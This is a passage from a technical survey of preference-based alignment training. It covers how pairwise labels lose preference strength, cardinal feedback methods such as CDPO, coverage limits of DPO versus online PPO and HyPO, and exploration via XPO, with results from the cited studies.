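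The experiment also leaves out cases in which backtracking helps, because both answers in every pair were correct, as with requests 1 and 2 in the earlier table. On a request like 3, the direct answer is wrong, and the annotator would presumably choose the answer that caught its mistake. The experiment shows that labels on pairs of correct answers discourage backtracking, but not that labels on a full dataset would. Zhao and colleagues also did not train a model on the labels. A developer who knows that backtracking is valuable can tell annotators not to penalise it, but this requires knowing in advance which habits matter.

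### Reading strength from inconsistent choices

The labels so far have contained no errors. The main reply to Zhao and colleagues is that errors are useful, because annotators contradict themselves more often when two answers are close. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks A over C only 52.5% of the time on request 1, where A leads by 0.1, but picks C 71% of the time on request 3, where C leads by 0.9. Across the three requests, A then wins 45% of its comparisons with C, and the fitted scores correctly favour C. With unlimited labels, a learner could recover every gap on every request and work out the best routing. Wang, Liu and Jin obtained positive results for RLHF under assumptions of this kind in 2023.

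Zhao and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt the assumptions. They see little reason to expect that an annotator's inconsistency tracks the strength of the preference, least of all for reasoning. Even if it does, a developer has to know the exact relation between the two in advance. And some plausible relations don't reveal strength. One of them is a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores:

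$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{u(y_1)}{u(y_1)+u(y_2)}$$

Here $u$ is the value of an answer. Choices depend on the ratio of two values in the linear version, and on their difference in the usual version, which replaces $u$ with $e^{u}$. In the linear version, the better answer wins 90% of the time whether the two are worth 0.9 and 0.1 on a medical question or 0.009 and 0.001 on a trivial one. An ordinary reward model would fit a gap of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, to both pairs.

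In the usual version, adding a constant to all the values for a request doesn't change the labels, but this is harmless because it doesn't alter how much any answer improves on another. In the linear version, multiplying them all by the same factor leaves the labels unchanged but does alter those improvements. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this kind of noise the distortion can grow in proportion to $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. They again find the ability that the trained model neglects, then make the requests that favour it valuable and all the others nearly worthless. This bound is larger than the $\sqrt{m}$ bound because the values for a request no longer have to add up to 1.

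Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. Because both choices are close to unanimous, how often people make them doesn't tell us that avoiding the misinformation matters far more.

They add that real datasets usually contain a single comparison for each pair, so the data don't show how often one answer would be preferred to the other. A reward model can still estimate how often answers of one kind beat another, because it learns from many similar pairs. But Nath and colleagues note that with limited data a model can treat an uncertain preference as certain, which corresponds to an infinite gap between the scores.

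The evidence is mixed on whether annotators' inconsistency measures the strength of their preferences. Some inconsistency comes from choices between options they value almost equally. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that people also contradicted themselves because they had no settled view or misunderstood the task, which would make an important preference look weak.

### What comparisons determine

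If the Bradley–Terry assumption can fail, what does a reward model learn when it does? Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the comparisons instead of from hidden scores. For a given prompt, let $n(a,b)$ be how often the data records answer $a$ beating answer $b$. For each pair that somebody has compared, the data determines one number:

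$$\frac{n(a,b)}{n(a,b)+n(b,a)}$$

This is the share of comparisons between the two answers that $a$ wins. A Bradley–Terry model can match all these shares only if the odds multiply along chains of comparisons. For example, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A has to beat C at 6 to 1. If A and C are evenly matched, no set of scores fits all three pairs.

One way of collecting data guarantees a fit. If the winner and the loser of each pair come independently from two separate sources, $p_+$ and $p_-$, then the scores

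$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

match the shares exactly. An answer that is four times as common among winners as among losers gets a score of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Developers come close to this when they take every winner from a large model and every loser from a small one, as the Olmo 3 team did. The ideal reward model for such data measures how much more likely the large model is to write an answer than the small one. That may go along with quality, but the number is not a quantity of quality.

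Pukdee and colleagues warn that editing the loser to make the winner breaks this independence, so the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for that data. Independence guarantees that the model fits, but the model can also fit without it. If each revision is compared only with its own original, no chain of comparisons can contradict the scores. But the revision always wins, which again implies an infinite gap between the two scores.

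Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores fit, training finds the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the real ones. Training measures closeness by KL divergence and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often, so a different mix of pairs produces different scores. In a test on artificial data with 16 items and 131,072 comparisons, the predicted shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley–Terry model had generated the labels and 6.6 points when it hadn't. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so more labels would not have removed the extra error.

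Comparisons also have to link the answers a developer cares about. The connectivity degree measures this. It is the lowest ratio, across all pairs of candidate scoring functions, of how much the two functions disagree on the pairs in the data to how much they disagree on the answers in a test set. If it is zero, two functions can agree on every comparison in the data and still rank the test answers differently, and no number of labels would show which is right. The margin, or gap between the true scores, also matters because a small error cannot reverse a large gap.

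To try this on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

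The two datasets that concentrate on safety have low connectivity to general requests and did worst. UltraFeedback did best, but it had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. Of the two safety datasets, the less connected one was slightly more accurate, contrary to the overall pattern. Four datasets are too few to show that connectivity predicts accuracy in general.

Accuracy here means ordering two answers correctly, which is a different goal from choosing well between requests. In one experiment, researchers replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ranks, which made the order easier to learn from small samples because it widened the smallest gaps. But this removed the original gap sizes, which a model needs to decide whether one request matters more than another.

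### How few cardinal answers are enough

One remedy from voting theory needs very little extra information. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, assume that every voter has ranked $m$ candidates and will also answer a few questions about how much they value the candidates. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, the voters are requests and the candidates are abilities.

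Acceptable Range Voting first asks each voter how much they value their favourite candidate. It then sets $t$ thresholds, each a fraction of that value, and finds how far down the voter's ranking candidates still meet each one. Because the ranking is already known, a binary search can find each cut-off in about $\log_2 m$ questions, where $m$ is the number of candidates. The method rounds each voter's value for a candidate down to the nearest threshold, or to zero if it is below the lowest threshold, and elects the candidate with the highest total.

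With $m$ options and $t$ thresholds, the distortion is at most $2m^{1/(t+1)}$. For 1,024 options, one threshold requires about 11 questions per voter and limits the distortion to 64, while ten thresholds require about 100 questions and keep it below 4. Setting $t$ to $\log_2 m$ always keeps the distortion below 4, so about $\log^2 m$ questions per voter are enough. For comparison, ranking 1,024 options takes nearly 8,800 pairwise comparisons.

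On the three requests from earlier, the method with one threshold rounds C's 0.9 down to 0.58, so C totals 1.73 against A's 2 and the method still picks A. With two thresholds, it rounds 0.9 down to 0.69, so C totals 2.08 and wins. Amanatidis and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds, with a worse constant, if every answer is off by up to a fixed factor. The argument also applies to a router, as long as sending every request to the same ability is one of its options.

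About $\log^2 m$ easier questions, such as whether one answer is at least three times as good as another, also give a constant distortion, provided that each voter's values add up to 1. That condition gives every request the same total importance, so these questions could not show that a medical request matters more than one about spelling.

The minimum number of questions is less clear. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that no fixed number of questions per voter keeps the distortion constant as the number of options, $m$, grows. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports their conjecture that about $\log m$ questions per voter would be enough. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little more information could also beat their bound for annotators who disagree.

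The theory counts questions per request, but a language model receives an enormous number of requests, and there is no ready-made list of its abilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reason to collect some cardinal feedback, such as flags on especially poor answers or the strength of a particular preference, but they leave open how to design and calibrate this feedback.

### Collecting the sizes

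Some datasets already record the strength of preferences, but ordinary training ignores it. Nath and colleagues use the scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave the answers in UltraFeedback, treating 7 or more as good and below 4 as bad. When both answers are good and about equal, they only train the model to imitate the nominal winner. When both are bad, they only train it to make the loser less likely. When the answers fall into different categories, they use the ordinary contrast between winner and loser. Their method uses both the size of the gap and the quality of the winner. They report better results than several other methods with Phi-3-mini, a small model, though they chose the weights partly by intuition and had little computing power to search for better ones.

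Whitfill and Slocum collected new labels. Five annotators looked at more than 25,000 pairs and stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The annotators reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Money gives the numbers a natural scale, since an improvement worth five dollars should be worth five improvements worth one dollar, whereas a mark of 5 out of 5 is not five times a mark of 1. Their variant of DPO, which they call CDPO, minimises

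$$\big(r_2-r_1-w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is the stated payment for moving from answer 1 to answer 2, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards that DPO defines through the model's own log-ratios. Unlike the DPO loss, this one has a minimum at a finite gap. It still depends only on the gap, so it doesn't determine whether either answer becomes more likely.

The clearest test used two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge whole models. They gave labels and payments for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, CDPO chose a model at least as good as the alternative 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 cases where they disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The payments therefore contained information about trade-offs between prompts. However, the test adjusted only one number, which set the mix of the two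 models, so it differs from ordinary training.

A simulation with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave a larger effect. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, but the labels were exact differences in the same reward model that scored the results, and people can't supply those. With the human payments, the results were more modest:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the better answer in held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
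| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs with a difference of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs with a difference of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the theory, because CDPO did better on the important pairs and lost some accuracy on style. However, both methods did barely better than chance on the unweighted pairs. The gain on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, is also only 2.1 points from a very low baseline.

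Whitfill and Slocum also use the payments as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. They take the model to imply that payments follow a logistic distribution, but the actual payments are more sharply peaked. This argument is weak because the model describes how one person's choices vary on a single pair, while the distribution of payments over thousands of pairs depends on which pairs were in the dataset. They also report that CDPO's rewards predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than DPO's, but this comparison favours CDPO, which was trained to minimise that error.

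The payments were hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more than they actually would. The method still works if everyone exaggerates by the same factor, but not if people exaggerate more for some kinds of improvement than for others. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each annotator's payments by that person's standard deviation, so that a generous annotator doesn't dominate. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to learn a single developer's preferences. If the aim were to add up what many people want, the adjustment would remove the difference between someone who cares a great deal about the answers and someone who hardly cares.

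## What a fixed dataset can teach about answers it does not contain

A preference label compares only two chosen answers, and this would be true even if it also recorded how strongly one was preferred. Training on these labels also changes the probabilities of all other answers. How those probabilities change depends on how well the data covers the answers a trained model might give, and on whether the model's new answers are checked during training.

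### One pair, three answers

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B about the blue sky half the time each and never gives a third answer, C. Annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. Three very different models fit these labels equally well:

| | A | B | C | Odds of A against B | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 2.72 | 0.58 |
| Second model | 65.8% | 24.2% | 10% | 2.72 | 0.58 |
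| Third model | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% | 2.72 | 0.58 |

The odds of A against B are the same in all three, so the DPO loss is also the same. C might be a better explanation than A, or it might be gibberish, and the labels contain no information about which.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives a starker example in which A always beats B. A model that gives A 10% of the time, C 90% of the time and B never minimises the DPO loss. PPO could not produce this model, because the reference model never gives C and the penalty for diverging from it would be infinite. The paper proves that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that some solutions minimising the DPO loss are ones PPO cannot reach.

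Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that this example relies on unrealistic conditions, because labels without exceptions imply an infinite gap in reward and the example lets the scores implied by DPO be arbitrarily wrong. Their proof requires the implied scores to be nearly right for the answers the reference model gives. The second model in the table meets this requirement, since its scores for A and B are each only 0.105 too low. Together, though, these errors leave 10% of the probability for C.

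In their proof the reference model never gives C, so the KL divergence is infinite and the model's objective is minus infinity. Real language models give every possible text a tiny probability, which makes the penalty finite. If the reference model gave C one time in ten billion, the second model's divergence would be about 2.1, compared with 0.11 for the first. That is still a large penalty when the rewards for A and B differ by only 1.

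### How labels can inform unseen answers

A neural network doesn't score answers independently, so labels on some answers affect its scores for others. Suppose each answer has two qualities, and the first answer has amounts (1, 0), the second (½, ½) and the third (0, 1). If the qualities are worth 1 and 10, the answers are worth 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparisons of the first two reveal a gap of 4.5. A model that scores answers by adding up their qualities will score the third another 4.5 above the second, although nobody compared the third with anything. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the third answer's probability rises to 99% and both labelled answers become less likely.

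This example comes from Song and colleagues, though their paper prints the two weights in the opposite order, which would make the third answer the worst. They also ran a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features and labels on only half of them. Both DPO and training on a reward model made the best answer, which was unlabelled, more likely and the labelled winners less likely. In a second simulation, with 500 answers and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unlabelled answers even though their rewards were random.

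A fixed dataset can teach a model about answers it doesn't contain if the model links them to labelled answers through the right features. If the model has learned to reward length instead of accuracy, it will do the same with unseen answers.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how much training has to rely on such inferences. Song and colleagues assume that the answers in the pairs come from the reference model, and define coverage by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any answer:

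$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Global coverage means that this holds for every possible model $\pi$. For any answer, there is a possible model that always gives it, so the reference model must give every answer with probability at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ different texts of 50 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least $10^{250}$.

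Local coverage requires the ratio to be bounded only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO can return a model with an arbitrarily bad objective even if its implied scores are accurate on the reference model's answers. They prove the same for IPO, a similar loss with a fixed target gap between winner and loser. If global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall from the best model is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the scores. For online training with a reward model, the same bound holds with $C$ replaced by the smaller constant from local coverage.

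DPO needs global coverage only to guarantee that it finds the best model. Without that coverage, it may still do well if the network generalises well. Claims that DPO and PPO are equivalent assume that the implied scores are right for every answer, an assumption that Song and colleagues consider unrealistic.

### Why local coverage is enough online

Song and colleagues count training with a reward model as online even if nobody labels the new answers, whereas Xie and colleagues would call this offline. The advantage in the proof therefore can't come from new labels.

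In PPO, the KL penalty can lower the probability of a response that the preference data does not contain. Suppose the reference model gives such a response, C, a probability of $10^{-10}$, and training accidentally raises it to 10%. About one PPO sample in ten is then C, and training subtracts $\beta\log(0.1/10^{-10})$ from its reward, which is about 20.7 with $\beta=1$. Developers limit a reward model's scores by clipping or rescaling them. If no score can exceed 5, C's total is at most about −15.7, and training makes C less likely. In DPO, no pair contains C, so nothing in the loss pushes its probability back down.

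The same reasoning limits how far the whole model can drift. Let the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model pays no penalty, so its objective is at least $-R$. The trained model's objective is at most $R-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, and it has to be at least as good as the reference model's, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

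This keeps the trained model inside the region where local coverage applies. The guarantee may still be weak. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the limit is 20, and a model within that limit could give some answer 10% of the time even if the reference model gave it $e^{200}$ times less often. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

Raheja and Pochhi explain the result differently. They say online methods explore and can find good answers missing from the data. That can happen in practice, but the proof doesn't use it.

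### Adding the penalty to DPO

If the missing penalty is the problem, one remedy is to add it to DPO, as Song and colleagues do in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, then samples new answers from the current model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. The update reduces the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the divergence. HyPO doesn't require a reward model because the new answers need no labels.

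They tested it on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models of two sizes, and on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| The same: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| The same: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
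| Chat: MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The KL divergence fell as intended, and the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 4 to 6 points. The summarization results are averages over three runs, and with the smaller model the difference in win rate is less than two standard deviations. In chat, DPO had lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10, and HyPO did little more than restore it. To save computation, the researchers trained only the last four layers of the network for the chat test.

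HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that coverage may not explain all of online training's advantage and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better. Zhang makes a similar case about iterative DPO, arguing on theoretical grounds that errors are better controlled in estimates from an explicit preference model than in scores implied by a language model.

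### Same labels, different answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful attempt to find the cause of that gap. It compares online and offline training using the same loss, IPO, and the same labelled pairs of answers. Offline training used the pairs directly. Online training first fitted a preference model to them, then used it to label new pairs of answers from the language model as it trained. The language models had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human judges, labelled the original pairs and carried out the final evaluation.

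On all four datasets the online models reached a higher peak win rate, and they generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The lead was largest on summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers searched over learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline models but used one fixed setting online, which makes the result more convincing. They then tested five explanations:

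| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more answers | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little gain, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| Offline data contains poor answers | Train offline on answers from the final online model | Slightly better than the starting model, but win rates stayed low |
| Preference models judge pairs more accurately | Compare accuracy with win rate | Hardly any relation |
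| Contrasting winners with losers does harm | Only imitate the winners | Gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| Models are too small | Use up to 11 billion parameters | Gap shrinks slowly |

In the first test, training on the saved pairs in their original order would repeat the online run exactly. After shuffling, the model trained on the same answers, but many came at a point when it was not yet, or no longer, likely to give them. Only heavy shuffling made the model worse. So a broader collection of answers wasn't enough by itself, at least with this loss. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the shuffled data falls far short of global coverage.

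Coverage mattered more in other conditions. When the models only imitated winners, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. On two of the three tasks with clear results, it also came closer to online training as the models grew. But a developer has to do the online training to get shuffled online data, so it is not a practical substitute.

In the accuracy test, offline models correctly predicted 60 to 70% of the labels in the original dataset and online models slightly under 50%, but the online models wrote better answers. Predicting which of two answers people will prefer is evidently a different skill from writing a good answer.

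Offline training improved when the pairs included at least one answer from the starting model. Pairs with a larger contrast in quality, and pairs in which both answers were better, did not help when the starting model was unlikely to give such answers. The experiments used small T5 models, which are far behind current systems, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

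*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compared DPO and PPO on chat and programming. It also tested iterative DPO, which samples new answers in each round, labels them with a reward model or a program and makes the latest model the new reference. The first three columns come from 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the last from the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama:

| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness against a public model | Chat reward | Programming contest problems solved |
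|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 52.1% | −2.12 | 0.532 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.611 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 0.678 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 0.718 | 22.4% |

DPO reached 95.8% only after the researchers changed its starting model and its training data. When it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, DPO gave 55.4% safe answers. Training that model to imitate the safe answers in the preference data before running DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, because the model and the data then resembled each other more. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9% without that filtering, but its answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

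DPO did far worse than PPO on the programming tasks, but differences other than the algorithm contributed to the gap. Test cases determined whether each program was correct, so PPO received an accurate score for every new attempt and did not need a reward model fitted to preferences. Ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, which the model might never have written itself, and the trained model eventually produced meaningless code. Iterative DPO used the model's own attempts with accurate labels and still did worse than no training, so the reliance on programs from a fixed dataset can't fully explain DPO's poor results.

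PPO also needed careful tuning. On an easier set of programming problems, a basic version lowered the model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the reward signal, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one raised the rate to 44.4%. A team that ran PPO without these changes could reasonably have concluded that offline training was better.

### How fresh the answers must be

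*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own answers and varied how often the model supplied new answers. In the offline version, all the answers came from the model as it was before training. In the others, the model generating the answers received the current weights every 100, 10, 5 or 1 training steps. A program checked mathematical answers, and a reward model ranked answers to ordinary user requests. The comparison method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO that scores each answer against others for the same prompt.

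| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| DPO, new weights at every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

On mathematics, copying the weights every 100 steps did as well as copying them at every step, with 58.9% correct. The advantage of online training therefore doesn't require perfectly fresh answers, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding on light shuffling. It also doesn't depend on which model wrote the offline answers, since they all came from the same model at an earlier stage. In some runs, however, the researchers updated the reference model along with the answers, so freshness may not account for the entire gain. GPT-4 judged the two chat benchmarks. With GPT-4o as the judge, the offline model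 scored 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and the fully online model scored 60.1%.

A model's own answers are not always better training data than a fixed dataset. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), they were three times as effective for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper proposes that training has two stages. A model that has barely learned the preferences benefits from varied data, and one that already follows them benefits from high-quality data. Tests on five model families with two training methods supported this division. A model at the first stage could get more variety from other models' answers than from its own.

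*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) kept the fixed data and changed the training instead. On instruction-following, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times higher after online training than after offline training. *Humanline* closed this gap with two changes to offline training. It replaced the reference model every few steps with a recent copy of the trained model, and it limited the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token, so that tokens outside the permitted range no longer affected the update.

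They derive these changes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities in gambles. In their view, online sampling works because it resembles people's impression of what a model is likely to say. This assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary gains, which the paper doesn't test. A simpler interpretation is that the limit on ratios keeps the model from changing much in response to data it would not produce, much as the penalty does in PPO.

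Liu and colleagues found that the method closed the gap only if the reference model gave the tokens in the data a high enough average probability at the start. Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pairs that include an answer from the starting model.

### The case for fixed data

The strongest argument for offline training is that it uses fewer resources. In the Llama-3.1 experiments, eight graphics processors only generated answers while 32 others trained the model. Liu and colleagues report that their offline variants ran up to six times faster than online training. On mathematics, their version of GRPO could sample new data up to 64 times less often without performing worse. Online training with human labels also needs annotators available throughout, which is one reason these comparisons use reward models and programs as judges.

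Developers can also reuse a fixed dataset, and the results above suggest how to choose one for a particular model. The dataset's answers should already be reasonably likely under the reference model, or the developer should first train that model to imitate them.

The safety argument for fixed data is weaker. Developers can read and filter the data before training, and they don't have to prompt a half-trained model for harmful text to label. But they can't tell from the data which unseen answers DPO will make more likely. In the safety experiment with Llama 2, new answers from the model helped more than the fixed pairs did. As a compromise, developers can collect answers in a few large batches and inspect each batch before training continues.

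### Whose answers, and what kinds

Online training uses answers the model currently gives, and it may also introduce kinds of answer that the original data lacked. Training on current answers can correct mistakes, because an answer the model starts to give too often will appear among the samples. HyPO gets some of this benefit without new labels by using these samples only to penalize drift from the reference model.

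A model produces new kinds of answer only when its output distribution shifts. Sampling from an improved model can make up for poor coverage in the original data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from the base model's answers, and shows that poor coverage harms such methods exponentially more than online ones. The result concerns difficult cases, and the analysis covers training in batches, with new answers sampled after each update.

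But that shift may never happen. Suppose C is the best answer about the sky and the model gives it one time in a million. If the model samples 10,000 pairs for labelling, the chance that C appears is about 2%. Perfect labels on the other answers would help only if they happened to make C more likely. Xie and colleagues prove that ordinary online sampling can fail in this way.

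## Exploring deliberately for better answers

If a model gives an answer once in 10,000 tries on average, it takes about 6,900 samples to have a 50% chance of getting that answer at least once. Nobody can label the answer until it appears, however good it is.

People can judge work they couldn't have produced, so preference labels could in principle help a model surpass the people who supply them. But online DPO collects labels only for answers the current model happens to sample, which is called passive exploration, and a model is unlikely to write a new and correct proof by chance. Xie and colleagues think this limits what preference training can achieve. Deliberate exploration steers sampling or training towards answers whose value is still uncertain.

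### How online DPO can stand still

The proof that passive exploration can fail uses only two answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward ½. The reference model gives A with probability $p=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$ and B otherwise. Online DPO draws its first pair from the reference model.

Suppose both answers in the first pair are B. Their log-ratios are equal, so the DPO loss is $\ln 2$ for every possible model, and training has no reason to change anything. The next pair then comes from the reference model again. The chance of drawing nothing but B for $T$ rounds is $(1-p)^{2T}$, which is still about 37% after $1/(2p)$ rounds, or

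$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

The proof makes A rarer as $\beta$ shrinks, and it can do so because a small $\beta$ makes it cheap to move far from the reference model. The KL penalty for always giving A is $\beta\ln(1/p)$, which is ⅛ whatever the value of $\beta$, while the gain in reward is about ½. Training should therefore make the switch. Here is the formula at three values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Chance that the reference model gives A | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
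|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

The proposition applies to any $\beta$ below about 0.087 and guarantees a shortfall of at least ⅛ in the training objective. At $\beta=0.02$ the shortfall in the example is larger, because the best model reaches 0.875 and the reference model reaches only 0.50.

Such small values of $\beta$ occur in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range for InstructGPT. But the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards for A and B were 10 and 5, online DPO could fail for 134,000 rounds even with $\beta=0.1$.

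Offline and iterative DPO also fail on this example. A model can train on its own latest answers and still never produce A, so the problem is different from the stale answers of offline training. However, the example doesn't allow for generalisation. A real model rarely writes the same answer twice, and labels on other answers can make an unseen one more likely, as in the simulations by Song and colleagues. The proposition therefore rules out a general guarantee for online DPO but doesn't show that a typical run gets stuck.

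### XPO, line by line

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose is Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which works as follows:

1. Start with the reference model and an empty dataset.
2. Draw a prompt, then sample one answer from the current model and one from the reference model.
3. Ask a person or a model which answer is better, and add the pair to the dataset.
4. Choose the next model by minimising the loss below, then return to step 2.
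5. After the last round, keep whichever model does best on validation data.

The loss in step 4 after $t$ rounds is

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(y'_i)\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO},i}(\pi)$$

where $y'_i$ is the answer that the reference model gave in round $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO},i}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on that round's pair. The first sum is new, and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. It falls when the model makes the reference model's answers less likely, whether they won or lost, which moves probability to other answers.

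The new term applies optimism in the face of uncertainty, a principle from reinforcement learning that a learner should act as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence allows. If they are that good, the learner benefits immediately; otherwise it learns that they are worse than it assumed.

In DPO, lowering the probability of familiar answers counts as optimism. For the best model, $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio equals its reward minus $V(x)$, the highest value that the objective can reach on the prompt. If the answer's reward is fixed, a lower log-ratio implies a higher $V(x)$. Pushing down the log-ratios of familiar answers therefore amounts to assuming that much better answers exist, and the DPO loss limits this assumption to what is consistent with the labels.

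In the example with two answers, suppose the first pair is again B and B. The DPO loss is the same for every model, but the new term is lower for a model that gives A. XPO therefore moves to a model that gives A, and the next pair will probably compare A with B. If A were worse, the labels would then push the model back to B.

Step 2 also differs from online DPO, which samples both answers from the current model. Xie and colleagues say that this sampling can keep the algorithm from exploring properly when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model already covers the good answers.

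### What the guarantee assumes

Leaving out some logarithmic factors, Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the best model found by XPO falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of models that training can reach, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and no model's log-ratio to the reference model exceeds $V_{\max}/\beta$ in absolute value. The proof assumes that $\Pi$ contains the ideal model, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that step 4 finds the exact minimum of the loss. The last assumption is demanding because the optimism term makes the loss non-convex, so training may settle in a poor local minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration is most needed.

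The coverability constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ replaces coverage by the reference model. It is the smallest number $C$ for which some single distribution gives every answer at least $1/C$ of the probability that any model in $\Pi$ gives it. That distribution doesn't have to be the reference model or one that anybody can sample from. In the two-answer example, an even mix of A and B shows that $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2, whereas the reference model's own coverage constant at $\beta=0.01$ is about 268,000. For real language models, the only general upper bound on $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the number of possible texts, but the true value could be far smaller if the models in $\Pi$ resemble one another.

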